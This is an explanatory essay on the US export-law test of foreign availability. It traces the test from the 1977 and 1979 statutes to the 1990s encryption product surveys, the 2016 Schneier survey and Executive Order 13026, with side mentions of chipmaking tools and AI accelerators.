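# Foreign availability as a test for export controls, from encryption to chipmaking tools

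## What the foreign availability test asks

In US export law, foreign availability means that a country denied a product by the United States can make a comparable one or buy it elsewhere, in quantities large enough that the refusal achieves little. Once the Secretary of Commerce formally finds foreign availability, the law's default is to lift the restriction. The reasoning is that the restriction reduces American firms' sales while depriving the target country of almost nothing. Opponents of encryption controls used this argument in the 1990s, and it has returned in disputes over whether China still depends on foreign chipmaking machines and AI chips.

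An export control is a rule that a product, software or technical knowledge may not go to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. It keeps a control list that describes each restricted item by its technical characteristics, and exporters apply to BIS for licences. *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, put the list at about 500 entries. It also reported that BIS reviewed 21,213 applications in fiscal year 2008, approved 84 per cent and denied 177, so a licence requirement is not a ban.

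An export control achieves little if the country's allies will sell the same goods. From 1949 the United States and its partners therefore coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, have agreed on common lists of military and dual-use goods since 1996, but the arrangement is looser, and as Fergusson notes, members cannot block one another's sales.

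Encryption, usually sold or shared as software, scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Lithography is the chipmaking step in which light prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers have been able to buy shine deep ultraviolet light through water (immersion DUV). The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines commercially. Etching then removes the material that the printed pattern leaves exposed, often with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. It needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. The number of accelerators a factory gets from its wafers depends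 on its yield, the share of chips that work. Whether foreign suppliers can provide enough is almost trivial for encryption software, since anyone with a copy can make a million more at no cost, but it can decide the test for machines and chips because their production lines have limited capacity.

### Where the test comes from

For the first decades of the Cold War, the law let the government restrict an export even if other countries sold the same thing. GAO, the audit office of Congress (then called the General Accounting Office), dates the change to 1977 in *Export Controls* (1988). That year, Congress added a foreign availability provision to the existing export statute in *Public Law 95-52* (1977). One complaint was that American exporters faced restrictions their competitors did not. In a 1979 review, GAO counted 38 categories of industrial goods that only the United States controlled,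 so American firms gave up sales that foreign firms could still make.

Congress then wrote the test into the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, in the form that later law built on. In the act's opening findings, Congress said that export restrictions can damage employment and the balance of payments, particularly when American restrictions go further than those of other countries. Section 5(f) required the Secretary of Commerce to review the foreign supply of controlled goods continuously. If the Secretary found that a target country could get a good in sufficient quantity and quality to make the licence requirement ineffective, he could no longer require a licence while the good remained available, unless the President judged that dropping the control would harm national security.

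Amendments in 1985 and 1988 appear to have made the test's quality standard harder to meet, but they eased the evidence rules for exporters. The 1979 text required "sufficient" quality, while the amended section 5(f) in the U.S. Code requires "comparable" quality. A crude foreign machine might be good enough for the buyer's purpose without matching the American one. In 1979 an applicant's uncorroborated word carried no weight. Under the amended text, the Secretary must accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supports them, unless reliable evidence such as a physical examination or an intelligence report contradicts them.

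Congress wanted the 1985 changes to shrink the list of controlled products. Mendelowitz (1987), in *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act*, testimony for GAO before a House subcommittee, reported that they had not done so. Industry had filed only three claims of foreign availability by February 1987. Mendelowitz suggested that firms doubted the process would lift controls on anything, did not know how much proof they would have to pay for, and feared exposing trade secrets. Most of their business was also outside the Soviet bloc, which accounted for only 3,867 of the 114,585 licence applications in fiscal year 1986.

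Congress repealed section 5 in August 2018, according to Counsel Stack's online copy of *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. The regulation implementing the section was still in force in June 2026, though whether it covers today's controls on AI chips is a separate legal question.

### From claim to finding

Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets out the foreign availability test. It applies only to items that the government controls for national security reasons, and it excludes the encryption products that moved to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. It separates "controlled countries" from all others. The 25 controlled countries include China, Russia and North Korea, and also Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been NATO members since 2004. A claim of foreign availability succeeds only if the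 foreign product meets all four of the regulation's criteria.

The item must be available in fact, meaning that the country makes it or can get it from a third country. Chinese production therefore counts towards availability in China just as an import would. The criterion is harder to apply when the third country has its own export controls. Under the amended statute, an item's presence on another government's control list is not by itself credible evidence that the government effectively stops the sale. The Defense Department objected to this reasoning in its 1987 comments, which GAO printed. It argued that a country could not be a source of foreign availability at all if it had CoCom-style controls that had earned it preferential treatment from Washington.

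The item must also come from a non-US source, meaning a person outside US jurisdiction. This criterion is awkward to apply when foreign products contain American parts. GAO examined a sample of cases and found that Commerce assumed a product was foreign unless clear evidence showed that it contained controlled American components. This working rule did not appear in the regulations.

Comparable quality has the most detailed definition. The foreign item must have the characteristics that the control list specifies, and it must resemble the American item in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and any other trait that bears on the reason for the control. The amended statute also let the Secretary weigh cost, spare parts, durability and the quality of the item's output. In 1987 the Defense Department complained that Commerce treated functional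 equivalence as enough and ignored measured performance. The difference matters a good deal for machinery, because two lithography machines may both print circuits on wafers while one prints finer lines, handles twice as many wafers an hour and breaks down half as often.

The fourth criterion, sufficient quantity, needs longer treatment and comes last below.

Almost anyone may start the process. A company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has refused a licence can file a claim within 90 days, and any party may ask at any time for the licence requirement on an item to be removed entirely. Technical advisory committees of industry and government experts can certify that an item is available to a controlled country, and the Secretary can open a case without a request. BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* describes the typical claimant as an exporter who has found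 that foreign buyers can get a comparable item more freely from someone else. A successful claim over a refused licence secures only that licence, for the quantities on the application. The Secretary will not approve the licence if that shipment alone would defeat the control, and the regulation warns against using a series of such claims to export gradually what the control is meant to withhold.

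The Bureau of Industry and Security lists catalogues, operating manuals, trade-press articles, photographs, sales receipts, shipping papers, eyewitness reports of a machine at work and a stand at a trade fair as possible evidence of foreign availability. It usually expects several kinds of evidence for each criterion, and it also uses information from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and foreign industry. A catalogue can help show whether a product is for sale, and perhaps its specifications, but it gives little indication of how many the maker can deliver. The evidence generally has this kind of weakness. GAO observed that the foreign manufacturer and the Soviet bloc purchaser held the best proof, such as actual sales and the bloc's military needs, and that neither was likely to share it with the Commerce Department.

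Once BIS opens a case on an outside claim, the Secretary has four months to decide and must notify the claimant and publish the result within five months. The limit for a committee's certification is 90 days, and a case that the Secretary opens has no deadline. Congress introduced the four- and five-month limits after long delays. The nine assessments that Commerce had completed by July 1987 took 16 months on average, and the longest took 28. Under the amended statute, if the government missed the date for publication, it could no longer require a licence for the item. Part 768 contains no such penalty. It also counts from the day BIS decides that the claim has enough evidence to justify an assessment, whereas the statute counted from the day the claim arrived.

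After a positive finding, the Secretary removes the national security control or approves the refused licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason not to. The Secretary must also remove controls on similar but less capable items. If the finding concerns a controlled country, the State Department also takes the proposal to partner governments, which have up to four months to review it, because the United States has promised them not to act alone. Part 768 still calls these governments "the former COCOM regime". A claimant can appeal a negative finding, and BIS can reopen any finding when the facts change.

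The first product to complete this process was the automatic wafer saw, a machine that cuts finished wafers into chips. Commerce began its study in September 1984 and reached a preliminary positive finding in June 1985. Defense took about seven months to reply. Commerce published its finding in July 1986, and controls on exporting the saws to the Soviet bloc ended in March 1987. Of the other eight completed cases in GAO's count, one ended in decontrol, three ended when Commerce decided that existing rules already required no licence, and four ended in negative findings, including one on step-and-repeat mask alignment systems, a type of lithography machine.

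### The override and the duty to negotiate

The President can keep a control in place despite a finding of foreign availability, on the judgement that losing the control would harm the security of the United States. No one can appeal this national security override. When it follows a private claim or a case that the Secretary opened, the government must publish the finding, the President's reasons and an estimate of the economic cost. It must also negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign supply.

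An override lasts six months. The President can extend it by up to twelve more by certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the foreign supply still exists when the time runs out, BIS has to lift the control. Under this procedure, the United States therefore has at most eighteen months to persuade the other countries to join the control. The amended statute also told the President to open talks promptly whenever he had reason to believe that a foreign supply might appear and that negotiation could prevent it.

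The duty assumes a supplier who can be persuaded to stop selling, such as a Swiss or Swedish machine builder that supplies Moscow. It is poorly suited to cases where the controlled country makes the item itself, because Washington would be asking that country's government to give up its own supply.

Early practice suggests that presidents used the override sparingly. GAO describes four cases in which Defense asked for one. The President declined in three of them, which covered jig grinders (precision machine tools), wire bonders (which attach the fine wires inside a chip package) and 16-bit microcomputers. According to Commerce, Defense then went back to the National Security Council to ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

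### How much is enough

Sufficient quantity generally means the amount that would make the control ineffective. For a controlled country, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it more narrowly as "the quantity that meets the military needs of that country", so that American exports would add nothing significant to its military potential. Total demand in the country does not matter, so a foreign supplier that covers a twentieth of the market could still supply enough, if the armed forces need only that twentieth and can get it.

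Suppose BIS requires a licence to export signal-processing cards to Country X if they perform more than 100 billion operations a second. An American firm makes a card that performs 120 billion and lasts eight years. A company in Country Y, which has no export controls, sells one that performs 115 billion, lasts seven years, uses the same technical approach and comes with a reliable supply of spares. An assessor would probably find the two cards comparable in quality.

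Now suppose the armed forces of X need 2,000 cards a year. The factory in Y makes 1,500 and has promised 900 of them to customers in other countries, which leaves 600 for X. Even if the military gets all 600, it is 1,400 short. American exports could fill the gap, so the control still keeps something of military value from X, and the claim fails on quantity even though it passes on quality. If the factory doubles its output to 3,000 and its other commitments stay the same, X gets 2,100 cards a year. That covers the military's need, so the claim succeeds without any change in either card.

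That second result assumes that the armed forces get their cards first. Suppose telephone companies in X want 8,000 of the same cards each year. Total demand is then 10,000 against a supply of 2,100. If the military takes what it needs, it gets its 2,000 and the companies share the remaining 100. If the cards are instead shared out in proportion to demand, the military gets a fifth of them, or 420, and is 1,580 short. The delivery figures are the same in both cases, but the correct findings are opposite. Licensing American cards for the telephone companies alone would not help much, because some of those sales would free cards from Y for the military. The number freed depends on how badly the companies still want more.

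The regulation does not settle which assumption to make, although its list of evidence leans towards the first. The list treats civilian use of an item abroad as a sign of sufficient quantity, apparently on the assumption that if civilians have a product, the military must already have all it wants. That may be a fair guess about a command economy that puts its armed forces first, but Defense did not accept it even for the Soviet Union. In 1987 it objected that Commerce regularly cited large-scale production or use in the Soviet civilian economy as evidence that military needs "have been or could be met", without serious numbers to support the inference. In its own comments on GAO's draft report, written a few weeks earlier, Commerce had rejected the draft's statement that the department lacked information on Soviet military needs, but it conceded that the criterion of sufficiency had been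 difficult to interpret. The list also counts evidence that a country is not trying to buy a product in the West, which is just as ambiguous because the country may have given up trying in the expectation of a refusal.

Production machinery raises a further problem because an army needs chips, not etching machines. Suppose one domestic production line can make a million chips a year and the armed forces need 50,000. That line covers the military need twenty times over, even if the country's commercial chipmakers are short of a hundred such lines. Under a literal reading of the definition, the Secretary would find the quantity sufficient and free the machines for export. An official who wanted to keep the control would answer that a large, modern chip industry is itself a form of military potential, so the "military need" would include most of the civilian industry. The same dispute is sharper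 for AI accelerators, because a company can train a model in a commercial data centre and an army can use it afterwards. Counting only the chips delivered to the army would miss most of the computing power used to produce the model.

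## Product counts: the surveys of foreign encryption

In the 1990s, the main evidence for the foreign availability of encryption was a growing list of products. Walker (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that Clinton administration officials argued export controls did not harm American companies because no foreign company sold comparable products. The officials did not count free programs on foreign internet sites as commercial. The Software Publishers Association, a trade group, responded by commissioning a survey of what was for sale. Stephen Walker's company, Trusted Information Systems, ran it from April 1993 to December 1997 with Lance Hoffman of George Washington University. Walker knew the government's side from 22 years in the Defense Department and its agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

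Much of the dispute concerned one cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had published in 1977. DES uses a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. American companies could export some products with 40-bit keys, but the government refused most applications to export DES. Forty-bit keys gave little protection. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, describes a French student who found one in eight days with 120 workstations and a few supercomputers.

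By May 1994 the survey had found 340 foreign products from 22 countries, and 155 of them used DES. Walker's staff had confirmed that 70 of the foreign DES programs and programming kits were available. They had also found 423 American products, including 245 that their makers could rarely sell abroad because they used DES.

The staff then ordered programs from suppliers in seven countries, including Germany, Israel and Russia, and the suppliers shipped them within days. A completed purchase is much better evidence than a catalogue entry, because it shows that the product exists and that the seller's government allows its export. But these orders went to the United States, and Walker himself reported that many countries allowed such exports except to the destinations that CoCom had restricted. A quick delivery to an American security company is therefore weak evidence that a ministry in a restricted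 country could have bought the same programs.

Walker's staff also examined several of the programs for flaws. They rated the DES code as first-rate but found shortcuts in how the programs used it. Some used the same starting value every time, so two files that begin alike and share a key can also begin alike once encrypted. Others built the key from whatever text the user typed. A password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, and a random DES key has roughly 345,000 times as many, so an attacker would do better to guess the password. Walker thought the programs adequate for commercial secrets but not for national security, and he found the same shortcuts in American products. That last finding helps an exporter who wants to prove comparable quality, though the shortcuts matter more to an intelligence agency that hopes to read the traffic.

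### The 1999 update

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the foreign half of the list. Hoffman worked with NAI Labs, the research division of the security company Network Associates, which had also taken part in the earlier survey. They counted 805 foreign hardware and software products from 35 countries, including 139 from the United Kingdom and 104 from Germany. Six countries were new to the list, among them Estonia, South Korea and Turkey. They also counted 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries, but that figure includes distributors, which may sell products made by other companies on the list.

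The table shows the new total beside three earlier stages of the list, which come from Walker, Denning and Hoffman and colleagues.

| Date | Foreign products | Foreign countries making them | US products |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1994 | 340 | 22 | 423 |
| December 1996 | 570 | 28 | 823 |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| June 1999 | 805 | 35 | not systematically updated |

The researchers found the 149 additions in three weeks. They posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists used by cryptographers, firewall engineers and writers of internet standards, and sent it to people who might know of foreign products. They also went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, but most of the new entries came from web search engines and company web pages. On its form, the Cyberspace Policy Institute (1999), Hoffman's centre at the university, asked for product literature but made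 the number of units sold an optional question.

It is hard to know how much of the growth came from new products and how much from finding products that the earlier search had missed. Mexico went from one product to six because the researchers discovered a single company, Seguridata, which had existed since 1996 and so could have been on the previous list. Most of Japan's rise from six products to 18 came from Mitsubishi. The new total of 805 is also a little suspicious, because it is exactly the old total of 656 plus the 149 new products. The researchers apparently removed nothing in a year and a half, although some companies must have stopped selling some products in that time. The three-week search also certainly missed some products, and Hoffman and colleagues reasonably expected that more time would turn up many more.

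The total of 805 products was also not the best figure for the 1999 debate, because the government had by then freed most products with keys of up to 56 bits from export licensing. The Senate Commerce Committee's record of its hearing on the PROTECT Act, a 1999 bill to loosen the controls (*S. 798*, 2002), includes Hoffman's testimony that at least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used encryption of the kind that still needed an American export licence. Many of the others offered only DES, which was losing its value. Jim Bidzos, an encryption company executive, told the same hearing that a group of companies and individuals had broken a DES message earlier that year in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

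Hoffman and colleagues arrived at 167 by looking for the names of five algorithms. They found 123 products with Triple DES, which runs DES with two or three keys for a total of 112 or 168 bits, 54 with the Swiss cipher IDEA, 36 with Blowfish, 12 with CAST-128 and two with RC5. These add up to more than 167 because many products offer several ciphers. Sorting by name could miss strong products and include weak ones. The count left out products whose only strong cipher was a 128-bit version of RC4, although the report describes foreign products that used it. It included products with Blowfish, which accepts keys as short as 32 bits, though many of them seemed to use its maximum of 448.

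The researchers judged quality more informally. Over the years NAI Labs had bought a number of foreign products through ordinary channels and downloaded many others. It judged that quality varied greatly everywhere and that foreign and American products were comparable on average. This opinion came from people with experience of the products, but the report gives no test procedure or scores to check it against.

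Another reason for some caution is that Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby that wanted looser controls, paid for part of the work. Its legislative counsel, Bruce Heiman, told the *New York Times* that the government now had to concede that foreign products existed and were of comparable quality. The claim that they existed is fairly safe whoever paid, because anyone could look up a listed product and try to buy it. The sponsor's interest matters more for the claim about quality, which depends on the researchers' judgement.

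### The study by Commerce and the NSA

The government had already studied the same market by different means. The Commerce Department and the NSA completed a joint report in July 1995 and released a declassified version the following January. William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of Commerce's export controls, described the methods to the Senate Commerce Committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (Reinsch 1996). Commercial officers at 31 American embassies estimated local demand and the American share of it, and the NSA's codebreakers analysed 28 foreign programs that the government had bought. Commerce also sent about 200 companies a questionnaire on what the controls were costing them and got 36 replies, which Reinsch called disappointing. He concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to put a figure on their losses.

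The department's press release, which the Federation of American Scientists posted online in its *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products Containing Encryption*, reported that American software still dominated world markets. Reinsch distinguished general-purpose software from security products, which helps explain how American companies could dominate while hundreds of foreign encryption products existed. Word processors, databases and other general-purpose programs with an encryption feature came overwhelmingly from the United States. Customers chose them for their main functions, and encryption had so far made little difference to sales. In the market for dedicated security products, American companies faced competitors from Britain, Germany and Israel, and local sellers often held much of their home market.

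The study was less favourable than the surveys on the quality of foreign products, finding that some of the 28 programs were less secure than their makers advertised. This is the most expert evidence on strength in the dispute, because the NSA presumably had the best analysts of anyone who examined the products and it looked inside them. It is also the hardest to check. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complained that the government had blacked out the analysis of foreign products in the public copies but left in the conclusion that American encryption was superior on the whole. The NSA also had an interest in the answer, since the spread of strong encryption makes its job harder. The government did not claim to have picked the 28 programs at random, so finding weaknesses in some of them is weak evidence of the proportion of weak products among several hundred.

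According to FAS's copy of the press release, buyers could not tell how strong a product was, so they sometimes chose a foreign one with DES on the label over an American one that seemed weaker. The American company lost the sale whether or not the label was true. But a customer who bought a badly built foreign program may have gone on sending messages that the NSA could read. A weak foreign product therefore supports the exporter's complaint about lost business, but gives much less support to the claim that the control no longer serves national security.

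### The 1999 list and the four criteria

Part 768 excludes encryption, so the 1999 list never had to pass the foreign availability test. The test's four criteria are still a good way to judge how much a count of products can show.

The list is good evidence of availability in fact for most of the world, but weaker evidence for the countries that worried Washington most. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, pointed out at the hearing that many foreign products came from countries with their own export controls. The 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on encryption controls in December 1998. Bidzos replied in his written statement that the arrangement was not binding and that Israel and South Africa did not belong to it. The best answer in the Senate Commerce Committee's record was an item outside the list of commercial products, a computer magazine that Hoffman had from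 a French newsstand with a CD-ROM of strong encryption programs attached. A government can hardly track everyone who buys such a magazine, even if it can refuse a company a licence to ship to Tehran.

Every entry has a foreign manufacturer, but that may not be enough to meet the second criterion, a non-US source. Hoffman and colleagues noted that some American companies had bought or financed foreign encryption firms, partly because those firms could ship from countries with looser rules. A claimant would have to show that such a firm was outside US jurisdiction. One of the programs on the French disc was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which an American had written and which had spread around the world despite the controls. A leaked American program can defeat a control as well as a foreign one can, but a test about foreign suppliers does not clearly cover it.

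Still, the count's strongest finding is that there were a great many suppliers, which would hold even on a strict reading. A President might cut off one Swiss toolmaker in the eighteen months that an override allows, but he would have little chance of cutting off manufacturers in 35 countries. Some of these manufacturers were advertising their freedom from American rules. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, told customers that its system had no "political" limits on key length.

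The list provides the least evidence of comparable quality. Each entry recorded a product's algorithm, its platform, what it encrypted and how the company distributed it. These details cover function and technical approach fairly well, but they could not show whether the programmers had made a mistake. Denning gives an American example of how much such mistakes matter. Shortly after the French student spent eight days searching for his 40-bit key, two researchers found that they could work out the keys of Netscape's web browser in under a minute, because the program did not choose them randomly enough. Sorting products by key length would not have revealed this flaw.

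The number of products partly answers the objection that some are badly built. If only one in ten of the 167 strong products were sound, there would still be 16 or 17, and a buyer needs only one. But a buyer who could not tell which were sound and picked at random would get a badly built one nine times out of ten. An army with its own cryptographers can probably choose well, and so can anyone who follows expert advice on a program whose source code is public. A small company that relies on the label may choose badly.

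Foreign availability also depends on what the foreign product has to match. In 1997 a foreign user of Netscape's or Microsoft's 40-bit browser could install SafePassage, a foreign add-on that passed the traffic through 128-bit encryption. SafePassage was a substitute if the controlled item is the encryption, but if the item is a browser with strong encryption built in, it was a somewhat less convenient way to get most of the same result. McNamara thought convenience mattered, and told the Senate Commerce Committee that foreign products were often harder to use than people claimed, because the supporting infrastructure was missing, and also less secure and less widely used.

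Quantity was hardly in dispute, because software can be copied freely, so civilian purchases do not reduce military supply. Walker described an error by the government's own standards agency, which put a document containing DES source code on the internet without an export warning. Computers in Denmark, Britain and Taiwan immediately copied it. The agency then moved the file and added a notice, but the document kept circulating abroad with the notice attached.

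Unlike copies of software, each piece of encryption hardware had to be manufactured. In 1994 Walker still described the foreign market as heavily weighted towards hardware and combinations of hardware and software, but none of the counts recorded how many units a manufacturer could make. By 1999 most of the new products were software, so the missing capacity figures had come to matter less.

### Existence and use

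The lists did not show how many people used the products. Denning noted that nobody knew how many copies were in use, and the *New York Times* made the same criticism of the 1999 report. Hoffman and colleagues partly made up for this with profiles of nine foreign competitors, including Brokat in Germany. Check Point, an Israeli company, reported more than 77,000 installations and held 23 per cent of the 1997 market for firewalls, which filter network traffic. Data Fellows of Finland named NASA and the US Air Force among its customers. These were clearly serious companies, but much of the evidence came from their own publicity, and a firewall customer might never have switched on the encryption.

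A single lost contract can be better evidence of substitution than a long list of products. Walker quoted a letter from Semaphore, a small American maker of DES equipment that had wanted to bid for a network security project at Hong Kong's immigration department. Semaphore asked the U.S. government in advance whether it could export the equipment and was told no. According to the company, all the competing bidders offered equipment from Racal, a British company. In this case, a particular customer wanted the product and had a foreign supplier ready, though the account comes from the company with the grievance.

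The four criteria do not include use, but use bears on whether a control is still effective, which depends on the control's purpose. At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing, Senator John Ashcroft described terrorists who bought encryption from Siemens in Germany and used it to send messages to and from the United States. Reinsch agreed that American law did not prevent this and said the policy had never been meant to. McNamara said she was worried about strong encryption everywhere, at a time when much of the world's communication was still unencrypted. One terrorist with strong encryption did not concern her, she said, because the government could find a solution for an individual case.

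If that was the purpose, a list of 805 products did not show that the control had failed, because most people had not installed any of them. Reinsch told the committee that use of 128-bit encryption was significantly below its availability. Ashcroft complained that officials brought up terrorists whenever he tried to help American industry, even though the officials admitted the policy would not stop them. He had a point, because defending the controls this way required evidence that they were slowing mass adoption, and low use alone did not show that. Denning cites a survey in which only 17 per cent of American businesses used encryption for confidentiality in 1995, although they could legally buy any strength. The controls may have held back even domestic use by discouraging software companies from building strong encryption into their products, as the Commerce and NSA study suggested,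 but much of the delay probably had more ordinary causes.

### The 2016 survey

Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. American and British officials were discussing laws that would make companies build backdoors into their encryption, so that police could read messages with a court order. The researchers wanted to know whether a person who distrusted such products could use foreign ones instead.

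Schneier and colleagues found 865 products, of which 304 were American and 546 came from 54 other countries. They could not determine where the remaining 15 came from. Germany had the most foreign products, with 112. About 44 per cent of the foreign products were free and 34 per cent were open source, meaning that anyone could read and reuse the code. The researchers collected about 600 products by asking readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then added more from Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They called the result a lower bound and were still adding entries at the last minute. The announcement of the results, *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier 2016), gave the number of foreign suppliers as 412, while the paper gave 374.

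The 2016 survey listed fewer foreign products than the 1999 survey, and very few products appeared in both. The fall casts doubt on the count as a measure of foreign capability, because strong encryption was far easier to get in 2016 than in 1999. The authors thought downloading might explain the fall, since users everywhere could now get the same programs and needed fewer local ones. Differences in how the surveys searched for and classified products could also account for some of it.

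The entries, each counted as one product, differ widely. Algeria's only product is free code that implements a cipher on Arduino, a small circuit board popular with hobbyists. OpenSSL, the software library that secures a large share of the world's websites, also counts as one product. Three entries, from France, Germany and Tanzania, descend from the same abandoned program, TrueCrypt. They come from separate suppliers, which is what matters to someone escaping an American law, but they could easily share a flaw.

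Schneier and colleagues judged quality from marketing material, a weaker basis than NAI Labs had in 1999. They saw no reason to think foreign products were better or worse than American ones, because both used the same published algorithms and programmers in every country make mistakes. The team wanted to catalogue products and did not have time to evaluate each in depth, according to the press report *Global Crypto Survey Proves Govt Backdoors Completely Pointless*.

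Even so, a product count is better evidence in the argument about backdoors than it was in the argument about exports. The people whose messages police most want to read are a small group with a strong reason to switch. They need a foreign product that works and that they and their contacts can install, even if it is unpopular or less convenient than an iPhone. The survey cannot prove that they would choose a secure one, and Schneier and colleagues accepted that careless criminals would stay with the compromised products. But several hundred alternatives in 54 countries are very strong evidence that careful people could evade a backdoor law in one country by switching.

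Existence and use were confused again that June, when CIA Director John Brennan told senators that American companies dominated the international market for encryption in apps and that foreign companies had only a "theoretical ability" to supply it. Schneier (2016), in *CIA Director John Brennan Pretends Foreign Cryptography Doesn't Exist*, responded by citing the 546 "non-theoretical" products in his survey. The count refutes the word "theoretical" but not the claim about dominance, and the survey itself had acknowledged that the most widely used products were American. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Corrects the Record on Encryption Following Open Hearing with CIA Director* was right on both points. It agreed that American companies dominated the field but insisted that strong foreign encryption was already available, about half of it free.

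## What the surveys did to encryption policy

The US government freed most strong encryption from individual export licences in January 2000, seven months after Hoffman's team had counted 805 foreign products. The legislative record suggests that the count had less influence than this timing implies. Between 1993 and 1999, members of Congress introduced several bills that would have tied encryption exports to what buyers could already get, but none became law. The President had also stopped the foreign availability test from applying to encryption in 1996, so the Commerce Department never had to respond to the surveys with a formal finding.

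### The Cantwell bill

Walker first presented the survey's figures to a House subcommittee on trade on 12 October 1993. Six weeks later Representative Maria Cantwell introduced *H.R. 3627* (1993), which went to the same subcommittee.

At the time, the State Department controlled most strong encryption as a munition, under the same law as weapons. Cantwell's bill would have moved it to the Commerce Department and barred Commerce from requiring a licence for software that was "generally available". This meant that anyone could buy the program through ordinary commercial channels, such as shops, mail order or downloads, and install it without much help. Unlike a foreign availability test, this would have covered a program on sale in Seattle even if no foreign company made anything like it, presumably because anyone could buy a copy and take it abroad. Foreign competition was a reason for passing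 the bill, but the text did not make it a condition. In a press release that Banisar circulated online (*HR 3627 Encryption Exports Removed*, 1993), Cantwell put the international market at stake at up to $6 billion to $9 billion a year.

On 18 May 1994 the House Foreign Affairs Committee attached the proposal to a larger export bill and approved it by voice vote, over the administration's opposition (Odessey 1994, *Encryption Dispute Persists as Export-Control Bill Advances*, US Information Agency). Six days later the Senate Banking Committee voted 19–0 for its own version. According to Odessey, the senators had worked out their encryption amendment with the NSA, and it called only for a report on how the controls affected American competitiveness. In June the House Intelligence Committee "gutted" the House bill, according to a chronology by the advocacy group Voters Telecomm Watch, *HR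 3937 now a dead end; House Rules Comm results* (1994). In July Vice President Gore (1994) wrote to Cantwell to thank her for moving the debate forward, but told her that the administration disagreed about how much the controls were hurting industry and how much relaxing them immediately would affect national security.

The survey's first 340 products were enough to persuade the committee that dealt with trade, but not the one that dealt with intelligence. The dispute was already about how much foreign products mattered, and neither Gore's letter nor the Senate amendment depended on whether they existed.

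### The National Research Council's report

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) was a two-year study for Congress, and its committee of 16 thought both sides were partly right. It concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run. The other was to let the government watch and influence what companies were building, which it could do because companies had to show it any product they wanted to export. If the aim is delay, a foreign product weakens the control only to the extent that people use it.

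On that basis the committee agreed with the government that the controls had slowed the use of encryption. Its main reason was that American products dominated general-purpose software, as Reinsch also described. Foreign encryption mostly came as a separate program that a user had to find, install and remember to run. Keeping strong encryption out of American exports therefore kept it away from most ordinary users.

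The committee also agreed with the critics that there were many foreign suppliers, that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download encryption from the internet, and that major powers used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. It doubted that the controls fully explained the low use of encryption abroad.

Walker's company had brochures for all of the 800-odd products its survey had found by then, American and foreign, but physical copies of fewer than 10 per cent. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found dangerous designs, even though companies would present their products in the best light there. One British program accepted a key of a single character. An Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. A Danish product built its DES key from eight typed characters, so a lower-case password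 gave less protection than the 40-bit encryption that American companies could already export. Walker's staff had also found this shortcut.

Despite these faults, the committee saw no reason to think that American stand-alone security programs were better on average than foreign ones. It cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

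The committee nevertheless recommended looser controls. According to Tech Monitor, it wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easily exportable and the limit to rise as technology improved, and it warned that strict controls would leave a gap for foreign competitors to fill. It also wanted policy to promote the National Research Council's larger goal, the widespread use of encryption to protect businesses, individuals and the government. Its case for looser controls depended on encryption's value to users and a forecast about competitors, not on the claim that foreign products had already made the controls useless.

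### Executive Order 13026

Before late 1996, the foreign availability test had barely applied to strong encryption. The State Department could consider foreign products when it licensed munitions, but was not legally required to. The law behind Commerce's controls did require it, so simply transferring encryption to Commerce would have given exporters a legal argument they had never had.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export controls in November 1996 but exempted it from the foreign availability test. In Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), he determined that exports could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that nobody could argue the facts about foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified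 information. The order therefore made the Export Administration Act's foreign availability provisions, and the regulations under them, inapplicable to these products. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products "in his discretion", but evidence that they were available could not oblige him to issue a licence or remove a control.

The secrecy argument is more reasonable than it may sound. Suppose an exporter claimed that a Swiss program was comparable to its own, and the NSA could read messages encrypted with the Swiss program. To win the case, the government would have to reveal this, but then the program's users would abandon it and the NSA would lose the intelligence.

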